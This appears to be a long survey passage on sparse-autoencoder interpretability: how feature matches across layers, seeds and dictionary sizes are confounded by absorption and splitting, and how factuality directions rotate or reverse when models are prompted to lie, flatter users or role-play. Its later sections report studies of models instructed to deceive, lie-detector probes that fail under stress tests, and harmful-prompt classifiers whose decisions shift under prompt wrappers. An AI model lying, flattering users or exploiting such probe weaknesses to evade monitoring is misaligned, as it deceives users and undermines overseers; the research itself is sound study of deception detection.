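To check whether a latent fires whenever it should, we need a feature whose correct value is always known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They compared the latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

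At layer 0, they found a clear case of splitting, in which one latent fired on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on words that begin with a capital "L". To detect such cases automatically, they trained a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. Adding the second latent raised the classifier's score sharply for L but barely changed it for N, so one latent was enough for N. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

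Absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3, one latent fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". A latent for forms of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" latent affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing what was left had no significant effect. The activation therefore still contained the information about S, and the model still used it, even though the latent that seemed to stand for S did not activate.

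SAEs learn absorption because it lowers their training loss. Suppose the S direction and the "short" direction are perpendicular, and the token "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct it. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the general feature is c times as strong as the specific one, absorption reduces the total from 1 + c to √(1 + c²), which is always smaller. An SAE that limits the number of active latents also benefits, because it needs one latent instead of two.

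Chanin and colleagues showed that the cause can lie outside the representation, using artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's latent for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. The features' directions were fixed, so changing which features occurred together was enough to change the dictionary. A feature could therefore appear to become narrower between two sites only because the SAEs were trained on different text.

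"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including those trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The reported count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the probe gets the first letter right, no latent for that letter activates, and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers. Researchers who compare later layers therefore can't use this method to rule out absorption.

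### Larger and smaller dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against the earlier hope that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. The paper defines a canonical set of features as unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They found that small dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in large ones often aren't atomic.

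Their test for completeness, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies something that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In an earlier account of this work, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, estimate that about 65% of the latents in a larger SAE are familiar and 35% are new. They call a latent new if its best cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE is 0.7 or less. These are the results for SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents:

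| Latents in the larger SAE | Adding the latent reduced the error | Adding the latent increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| New | 628 | 29 |
| Familiar | 281 | 598 |

One new latent fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". If the two dictionaries had come from neighbouring layers, a researcher using the same rule would have reported 657 features as new in the later layer. But both dictionaries come from the same layer, so the information was in the model's activations all along.

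The cosine predicts well whether new latents reduce the error, but it is less reliable for familiar latents, about a third of which also reduced it. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma.

Larger dictionaries also split latents. A single weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE split into latents for individual days in the one with 49,152. Its direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions. This suggests that, at the same layer, the model represents both something common to all weekdays and something specific to each. Whether an SAE captures this structure with one latent or seven depends on the dictionary.

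Merging can result from the same pressure for sparsity. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one at a time.

If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. With a matching cut-off of 0.7, "blue" counts as splitting into three latents, and each combined latent counts as a merger of two features. If the cut-off is raised to 0.75, six features count as lost and nine as new, even though the network hasn't changed.

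Leask and colleagues found latents in a larger SAE that each resembled several latents in a smaller one. They also trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the best dictionary size depends on the task. Dictionaries used to compare two sites should therefore at least match in size and sparsity.

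### A different random seed

Dictionaries of the same size can still contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose, whose two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight.

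Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The matching procedure paired it with a latent for small groups of characters inside longer words, with an average cosine of 0.10.

The SAE Match experiments, which supplied the earlier evidence about layers, used Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs began with the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the experiments' good results probably depend on this. Training must have changed the shared starting arrangement, because pairing latents by index number worked poorly. But the shared seed could still have made the dictionaries more alike than independent ones would be, and only repeating the experiments with different seeds would show by how much.

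In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting values, to measure how reliably each latent reappears. They counted a latent from one SAE as reappearing in another if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The agreement is better than in Pythia, perhaps partly because the dictionary is smaller and this test ignores the encoder.

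Individual unstable latents had little effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. Cross-site comparisons that count every latent equally therefore give a lot of weight to unreliable latents that matter little to the model.

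Stability depends on the model having been trained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their firing well. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In an older type, which penalises total activation instead of fixing the number of active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, while the main type explained 89% at similar sparsity.

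### More training data

Longer training reduces the disagreement without removing it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The second column counts latents whose encoder and decoder vectors are both matched to the same latent in the reference. The third counts only those where both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

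| Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would have had no reason to distrust the individual latents. Agreement on a latent's partner isn't enough either. In one example from another SAE type, a latent for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

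These figures may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give the index numbers of three matched pairs, and in two of them the number is the same in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting values.

Dictionaries trained on different amounts of data provably converge, but only under two strong conditions. Training has to approach the best possible solution, and all the best solutions have to contain the same latents, apart from their order. The results from different seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

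### Optimal transport between dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues respond to splitting by dropping the requirement that each latent has a single partner. They give every latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy (mean squared activation). They then look for a transport plan P, in which Pⱼₖ is the amount of weight that latent j in the first SAE sends to latent k in the second. Each latent must send out exactly its own weight, aⱼ, and each partner must receive exactly its own, bₖ. Among all such plans, they choose the one that minimises

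Σⱼₖ cⱼₖPⱼₖ + ε KL(P ‖ ab), with cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ).

Here ρ is the co-activation of two latents, so the cost c ranges from 0, when the two always fire in proportion, to 2, when they never fire together. The last term measures how far the plan is from spreading every latent's weight over all possible partners, so a larger ε spreads the weight more widely.

Suppose a parent feature splits into four children with equal energy. Its co-activation with each child is the square root of a quarter, or 0.5. A rule with a threshold of 0.8 would count this as one lost feature and four new ones, although the children together cover every case the parent did. The transport plan instead sends a quarter of the parent's weight to each child.

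However, the quarters alone don't establish that a split occurred, because the plan, like a permutation, has to send everything somewhere. If these five latents are the only ones involved, the rules about weight force the same quarters for any four latents with equal energy, related or not. To identify true children, we also have to look at the cost, which is 1 for each true child and 2 for a latent that never fires with the parent.

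Absorption gives a different pattern. Suppose 20% of the energy of the "starts with S" latent comes from the word "short", and another latent in the second SAE has absorbed that part. The plan sends 80% of the "starts with S" latent's weight to what remains of it and 20% to the absorbing latent, which also receives all the weight of the old "short" latent. The old and new "starts with S" latents have a co-activation of 0.89, so under a threshold of 0.8 the latent would count as having persisted, even though it no longer fires on "short".

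Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for the latents in isolation, as ε approaches zero, but in a full dictionary other latents can take some of the same weight. The interpretation can also fail if the costs compare the latents' effects on the output instead of their firing. In their counterexample, the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions, and the plan sends the specific latent's weight to the wrong partner.

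### What the transport experiments found

The main experiments compare five SAEs, each with 64 latents, trained from different seeds on the same layer of a tiny story-writing model. Only 1.1% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 when matched by decoder direction. Matching by co-activation with the same cut-off raised this to 31% on stories about animals and 29% on stories about families. The model was the same throughout, so a researcher who compared directions across two sites and found no counterpart for 99% of features could not conclude anything about the sites from that result.

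The two latents for "mom", "dad" and "my" come from this experiment. Since 98.75% of the first latent's weight makes up 54.76% of the second's, the first has about 55% as much weight as the second. It couldn't have made up more than about 55% of the second even if the two had fired in perfect proportion. The asymmetry reflects their relative size, and we would need to measure their co-activation to know how closely their firing agrees.

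The plan depends heavily on ε. The table gives two measures of how diffuse the plan becomes. One is the share of weight that stays in place when an SAE is compared with itself, which should be 100%. The other is the effective number of partners per latent when the two SAEs have different seeds.

| ε | Weight that stays in place in a self-comparison | Effective partners across seeds, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
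| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

At ε = 0.30, the value Suvorikova and colleagues used for their main comparison, a latent seems to split into dozens of pieces mostly because the method spreads it out. Some sharing remains at 0.03, so SAEs trained from different seeds do divide the activations differently. The overall cost calls for the same caution, because it averaged about 1.03 between seeds on animal stories, but comparing an SAE with itself gave about 0.38.

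The text's topic had a smaller effect on the overall cost, which was 2.6% higher for family stories than for animal stories. About 64% of this difference came from energy moving to different latents, and the rest from changes in the latents' co-activation. Three larger models, with ten seeds each, showed no clear difference between the topics. Individual matches were more sensitive to topic. In the tiny model, the fraction of weight passing between particular latents differed between topics in 91 of 120 tests.

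In the larger models, the lowest-energy latents together held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost. This fits the finding that the latents most likely to change with the seed are rare.

### Following groups or subspaces instead

If single latents are unreliable, perhaps researchers should track groups of latents, or the subspace a group spans. The stitching experiments offer some support for this. Leask and colleagues linked latents in two SAEs whenever their cosine exceeded the cut-off, then swapped whole connected groups. On average, the swaps improved the reconstruction and reduced the number of active latents. A weekday latent in one SAE could be exchanged in this way for its seven children in the other.

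Gerasimov and colleagues make a stronger case with artificial data. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane within it. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of latents can describe the same plane. The SAEs still found similar subspaces for those 20 features.

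Unstable latents in GPT-2 follow a similar pattern. A classifier trained to recognise them by direction in one SAE worked almost as well in others. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents in the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds often use different axes for the same region, though they don't claim this explains every unstable latent.

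However, the region's effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so two latents both belonging to the region is very weak evidence that they represent the same thing.

Comparing subspaces can also miss real changes. If two features exchange directions, the plane that contains them stays the same, so comparing planes would show no change, even though a reader for one feature would now detect the other. Comparing groups can miss changes too. Two latents can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other, so a connected group can contain latents that have little in common. If the similarity cut-off is low enough, all the latents form one group that persists through any change.

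Groups of latents are still the better unit for a feature such as "French", which one dictionary may cover with one latent and another with two. But the researcher should choose the group at the first site before seeing the matches at the second, because choosing it afterwards makes persistence too easy to find. The researcher should then test whether the group's counterpart at the second site detects French in new text.

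### A retraining baseline

To separate changes in the model from changes in the dictionary, we need to know how much SAEs trained at the same site differ. We would train several SAEs at each site with different seeds but the same size, sparsity and amount of data, then use the same rule to match features within each site and between sites.

Suppose 42% of latents match between two SAEs trained separately on layer A, 42% match between two trained on layer B, and 36% match between an SAE on A and one on B. The comparison across layers leaves 64% of latents unmatched, but retraining on the same layer already leaves 58% unmatched, so the change of layer accounts for 6 percentage points. Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-2's latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, but we can't tell how much of this the model caused without a same-layer baseline that uses their cut-off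 of 0.95.

The baseline for how much latents change under retraining has to come from the sites being compared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, so a baseline from a late layer would make latents in an early layer look more changeable than they are. They also found that latents with a match in GPT-2's next layer were mostly stable. Many of the latents that seem to vanish between layers might therefore also have disappeared if the dictionary had been retrained.

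Subtracting rates can't show whether a particular latent is missing at B because of the random seed, but training several SAEs at each of A and B can help determine this. If a latent appears in all ten SAEs at A and none of the ten at B, unlucky seeds are a poor explanation. Even if each SAE at B had only a 50% chance of finding the latent, all ten would miss it about one time in a thousand. The result still depends on the rule used to match latents across SAEs.

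Retraining with new seeds can't reveal an error that every SAE makes. Absorption lowers the training loss, so SAEs with different seeds may all leave the same gap in the "starts with S" latent. If the S direction becomes stronger relative to the "short" direction between two layers, SAEs trained on the same layer could all divide the two features the same way, but differently from SAEs trained on the other layer. Varying the SAEs' size and sparsity would reveal some of these cases. A linear probe is a more direct check because it can detect the feature even where the latent doesn't activate.

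Probes could also test whether the model itself splits a feature. Suppose we train a probe at each layer to detect French in news, then test each probe on fiction. If the news probe works on fiction at layer A but fails at layer B, while a probe trained on fiction at B works well, the model has probably begun to encode the two kinds of French differently. If the news probes work on fiction at both layers, but the dictionary has two latents for French at B, the dictionary has more likely split a feature that the model still represents as one.

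## Whether features keep their meaning when the prompt changes

We can use the same SAE on two prompts, which avoids the retraining noise that complicates comparisons between layers. We still have to check separately whether the same latents fire and whether a given direction keeps its meaning. A latent might fire on both prompts but track truth in only one, or it might stop firing even though the model still represents the property it tracked.

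Most of the evidence on whether features keep their meaning concerns factuality directions, which separate true statements from false ones. Researchers know which statements are true, so they can check what a direction tracks in each prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that just telling a model to judge correctness changes the geometry of these directions and how well truth probes generalise.

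### Conversations that reverse a factuality direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a factuality direction through several conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B:

1. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was the right answer to half of them.
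2. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token.
3. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activation whether the answer was right. Its weights, w, are a reader for factuality.
4. They kept w fixed, placed a conversation before the questions, and compared the scores of right and wrong answers.

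The margin is the sum of w·(h₊ − h₋) over all questions, where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the right and wrong answers to a question. A negative margin means that wrong answers score as more factual than right ones on average. Anything the conversation adds equally to both activations cancels within each question. Any constant difference between "Yes" and "No" cancels in the sum, because each is the right answer to half the questions.

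A reader fitted without any preceding conversation was easy to reverse. Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day", when every answer should be the opposite of the real one, and added two examples. The margin on new questions became negative, and a similar reader for ethics also reversed. These readers may have been tracking the expected answer instead of the truth. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts, still labelled by the truth, to the training data so that the new reader could not rely on the expected answer.

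The improved reader still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had. The reader came to score wrong answers about each conversation's topic as more factual than right ones, while the margin between right and wrong answers to general questions stayed roughly the same.

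The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness. On general questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations.

The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, even when they covered similar subjects. After the chakras conversation, asking the model to review its mistakes partly restored the original margin. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think role-play explains the reversals better than a change in the model's knowledge does. They tested only a few conversations, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, showed little reliable change.

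The effect of steering could also reverse. To test this, the researchers fitted another direction, at the token before the answer, to separate questions whose right answer was "Yes" from the rest. With no preceding conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, adding it still made "Yes" more likely, even though the factuality margin had reversed there too. So we can't predict which way steering will work at one token from a reversed reading at another.

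### Honest and lying prompts

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied how such a reversal develops from layer to layer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and told it either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated a factuality direction by subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones.

In the early layers, the honest and lying directions are almost parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, they move apart, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite. This pattern appeared with most of the 156 system prompts that the researchers wrote to make the model lie, and also when they gave the model a motive to mislead, such as making a sale, without telling it to lie.

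Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) found something similar in Llama 2 70B in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. Truth probes on the outputs of attention heads pointed the same way under honest and lying prompts until about layer 23, after which many pointed in opposite directions. Accuracy fell to 10% for some probes when they were applied to the other kind of prompt, which means they still separated true statements from false ones but with the labels reversed.

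Yang and colleagues tested three other tasks. In a spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. In a sycophancy task, the system prompt tells the model to agree with a user who holds a false opinion. In a hallucination task, which served as a control, they compared questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, without telling it to change its answers.

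They measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second. The largest possible drop is 2, when directions go from parallel to opposite. To see how large a drop chance would produce, they shuffled the true and false labels (or the equivalent labels in the spatial task) 10,000 times.

| Task | Mean rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
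| Lying | 1.45 | Below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 1.40 | Below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The spatial result matters because nobody is being dishonest. It suggests that the geometry comes from reversing an answer, whatever the answer is about.

The other two results are less clear. Yang and colleagues describe rotation in sycophancy, but shuffled labels produced a score at least as high 63% of the time. The hallucination score is the lowest of the four but still higher than chance would explain, which is a problem for a control. Yang and colleagues point out that true and false statements are poorly separated in that task and lie along a curve, so the cosine is less informative. The score is also the largest of 256 differences between layers, so noise tends to raise it.

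To look for causes, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. Most heads had little effect alone, but a few in the middle layers, mainly 13 to 15, had a large effect. As they replaced more of the most influential heads, the answers moved towards lying and the factuality direction rotated further. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

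Yang and colleagues say that this doesn't establish that rotation causes lying, since the same heads could cause both the rotation and the lying. Averages over many statements also contain little information about whether a particular statement is true, so these heads probably supply the instruction to lie, which other parts of the model combine with the truth of the statement.

### Truth or the coming answer

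In their main analysis, Yang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model followed its instructions, so it answered "True" to all true statements under honest prompts and "False" to them under lying prompts. The direction they measured could therefore represent either whether the statement is true or which answer the model is about to give.

A simple model shows how an answer feature could produce the whole pattern. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let a be 1 if the model is about to answer "True" and −1 if it is about to answer "False". Suppose the activation is

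h = m + tT + aA,

where T is a direction for truth, A is a perpendicular direction for the coming answer, and m is everything else. When the model is honest, a = t and the measured factuality direction is 2(T + A). When it lies, a = −t and the direction is 2(T − A). The cosine between the two is

(‖T‖² − ‖A‖²) / (‖T‖² + ‖A‖²).

| Length of A relative to T | Cosine between honest and lying directions |
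|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.8 |

If the answer feature grows stronger from layer to layer, the measured directions go from parallel to nearly opposite even though neither T nor A changes direction. We can reasonably expect this growth because the model has to compute an answer before it can output one.

This doesn't prove that the model has two features. We can write any two directions of equal length as T + A and T − A, so the equation would also fit a single truth feature that rotated. Relabelling the same data doesn't help either, because the lying direction changes sign if we group the activations by the coming answer instead of by truth. The cosine then starts near −1 and ends near 1, and we would report that the answer direction had rotated.

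A similar explanation could apply to the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Their reader might combine truth with a feature for what the character the model is playing believes. The two would agree in ordinary prompts, and might also agree on opposite day, when the model plays someone who knows the right answer but gives the wrong one. If truth adds 1 to a right answer's score and subtracts 1 from a wrong answer's, and the belief feature adds 3 to the answer the character believes and subtracts 3 from the other, the right answer to an ordinary question scores 8 more than the wrong one. When the character believes the wrong answer, this margin becomes 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. General questions would keep their margin of 8 because the character still believes the usual answers to them.

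The transport rules treat a reversal between honest and lying prompts differently:

| Rule | What it implies at a late layer |
|---|---|
| Fixed direction | The honest direction is still the same feature, but it now gives true statements low scores |
| Function, judged by inputs | Truth has turned almost 180°, because the opposite direction now picks out true statements |
| Function, judged by effects | The feature is whichever direction has the original effect on the answer, which we can find only by steering in both prompts |
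| Computation | Truth becomes whatever the early truth direction turns into under each prompt, which may include its effect on the answer |
| Shared dictionary | Separate latents for truth and the answer would count as two features, while a single latent would count as one feature that fires on different statements |
| Local matching | Each prompt has its own truth direction, and the match between them reverses it |

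The functional view can therefore give conflicting results, because a direction that always makes the model answer "True" has the same effect in both prompts but responds to opposite statements. On the shared-dictionary view, the result depends on the training text. If that text contains only honest answers, a statement's truth always matches the answer the model is about to give, so one latent can represent both. On the local view, matching through a third prompt might give a different result, as with the clusters discussed earlier.

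### Experiments that could separate them

We could separate a statement's truth from the answer the model is about to give by varying the question as well as the instruction. For example, we could ask either "Is this statement true?" or "Is this statement false?" and have the model answer "Yes" or "No". This also separates the claim the model makes from the word it uses. If the statement is true, an honest model will answer "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second, but make the same claim both times.

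The table gives predictions for how a direction calculated from true and false statements would compare with the direction for an honest model asked "Is this statement true?"

| Instruction and question | If it tracks truth | If it tracks the claim | If it tracks the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest, "Is it false?" | Same | Same | Reversed |
| Lie, "Is it true?" | Same | Reversed | Reversed |
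| Lie, "Is it false?" | Same | Reversed | Same |

Existing prompts often mix these cases. For example, one of the prompts that Campbell and colleagues classify as lying only tells the model to answer "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, which is closer to using a code than to lying.

Steering would provide a second test. If a direction represents the answer the model is about to give, adding it should push the model towards "True" under both honest and lying prompts. If it represents truth, which later layers reverse when the model is prompted to lie, adding it should push the model towards "True" under honest prompts and "False" under lying ones. Repeating the test at successive layers would help locate where the model turns a judgement about truth into an answer.

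Failed lies, in which the model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie, already offer a weak version of the relabelling test. The answer still matches the truth in these cases, so an answer feature would not reverse. Yang and colleagues report a mean rotation score of 1.03 for failed lies, compared with 1.45 for successful ones. The lower score is consistent with an answer feature, but 1.03 is still well above zero, and the result covers only six prompts.

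*Not One Belief* (2026) provides more evidence that a truth probe can follow an answer. It fits a probe on the first turn of a dialogue and applies it unchanged after the user replies. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's reading moves with the answer the model keeps.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes track truth or something that usually accompanies it. They built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property:

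- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The system prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express this belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has square brackets and the right one has round ones.

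Each of the eight earlier probes in the study failed on at least one dataset. A new probe trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three tests.

The probes were also tested on 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the strictest version, the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the earlier probes failed, and the new one performed best overall across these tests and the three datasets. This suggests that a linear probe can still find the truth while a model plays a character who denies it. One of the three models was Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the conversation experiments, but a short character prompt may affect it less than a long conversation does.

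Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a similar conclusion with historical characters such as Darwin. Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the characters reliably, but changed its representation of truth very little. But false claims that the character would have believed did score higher, relative to their scores without the prompt, than other false claims on the same topics. The results were similar whether the claims were in the user's message, where the model was not asserting them, or in the model's own message.

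These results suggest that role-play is more likely to add a signal about the answer or the character's beliefs than to reverse how the model represents truth. A direct test would be to train one probe on honest and lying prompts together, with truth as the label, and apply it to the late layers under new lying prompts. If the probe worked, truth would still be readable along a fixed direction. If it failed but separate probes worked for honest and lying prompts, truth would have to be read differently in the two kinds of prompt.

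### Which latents fire

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how changes in wording affect which latents fire. They used 1,000 prompts and 27 existing sparse autoencoders from eight language models. They changed each prompt in six ways but kept one phrase intact, and compared the latents at the last token of that phrase.

The table shows what share of the latents active in either version are active in both. It also shows the average size of the changes that recur across variants of the same transformation, scaled so that the mean of the six transformations is 1.

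| Transformation | Example | Shared latents | Size of recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Add a sentence about an office window | 38% | 1.47 |
| Distracting context | Add an unrelated note and say to ignore it | 36% | 1.34 |
| Instruction wrapper | Ask the model to restate and answer the request | 39% | 1.20 |
| Format wrapper | Put "Prompt:" in front | 38% | 1.16 |
| Punctuation | Add a comma after "tickets" | 69% | 0.53 |
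| Word substitution | Replace "Maya" with "Olivia" | 78% | 0.31 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence switched off about 47% of the latents that had been active. In all 27 SAEs, added context and wrappers had larger recurring effects, on average, than local edits. In Pythia-70M, blocking attention to the added context reduced its effects to less than 10% of their original size, so most of the change came from information that attention carried over from the added text.

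The changes were also consistent. Mei and Ma tried five versions of each transformation and selected latents that responded to at least four of them, with at least 80% of the responses in the same direction. They kept up to 20 of these latents, choosing those with the largest changes, and checked whether each moved in the same direction on wordings not used for selection. The selected latents did so 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets of the same size from the same pool of 400 strongly changing latents.

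The random sets score well partly because latents can't have negative activations. If a latent's activation is zero on the original prompt, it can only increase, which guarantees some agreement in direction. In a harder test, Mei and Ma left out one version of a transformation when selecting latents. Agreement on that version was 85% to 89%, depending on how strict the selection was.

Some of these changes affect tools that use the latents. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from SAE latents in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Transforming the prompts changed 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the transformation. Restoring up to 20 of the selected latents to their original values corrected about 72% of the errors on transformed prompts. Mei and Ma restored the values only inside the classifier, so the experiment didn't measure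 how the latents affect the language model's own output.

None of this shows that the latents changed meaning. A token's activation can contain information about everything before it, so a sentence about an office may correctly activate latents for offices. Some of the latents that stop firing are harder to explain.

### Adjectives and translations

If SAE latents worked like a list of properties, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate latents for the colour and leave those for the shovel on. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns. They added up to five compatible adjectives to each noun and compared the latents active on the noun itself.

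When adjectives were added to a noun, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents typically stopped firing. The losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. In artificial data made from known, nearly perpendicular features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of the expected latents, so the losses seen in language models are not inevitable when an SAE reads a combination of features.

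Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to the activations of previous layers to find out whether the missing latents had been active earlier. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had fired at some earlier layer. The model may have used these features and then stopped representing them at the noun. But this check would miss any feature whose direction had rotated between layers.

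Absorption doesn't fully explain the losses either. Bolik and colleagues found similar patterns in Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep general latents from being absorbed. Most of the previously active latents had encoder scores close to zero at the noun, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed. Counting latents as on or off exaggerates such changes, because a tiny drop can turn a weak latent off. In SAEs that fix the number of active latents, each newly active latent also has to replace another.

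Comparing translations can test whether features are shared when almost all the words differ. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the active features of matching English and French texts and found that the overlap increased with text length. This may be because longer texts accumulate incidental activations, or because the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

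Jermyn and Gurnee compared individual sentences from matching paragraphs to distinguish these explanations. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first, although last sentences are not longer on average. In unrelated English and French texts, the first sentences shared more. This pattern supports the second explanation, since features should become more specific to the subject as the context grows. They present these results as preliminary and suggest that comparing short sentences may underestimate how much two languages share.

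### Why a fixed dictionary can't test identity

All these comparisons count latent 7 in one prompt as the same feature as latent 7 in another, because the SAE applies the same reader and threshold everywhere. When a latent fires, we know that its reader's score was above the threshold, but not what the model uses that signal for.

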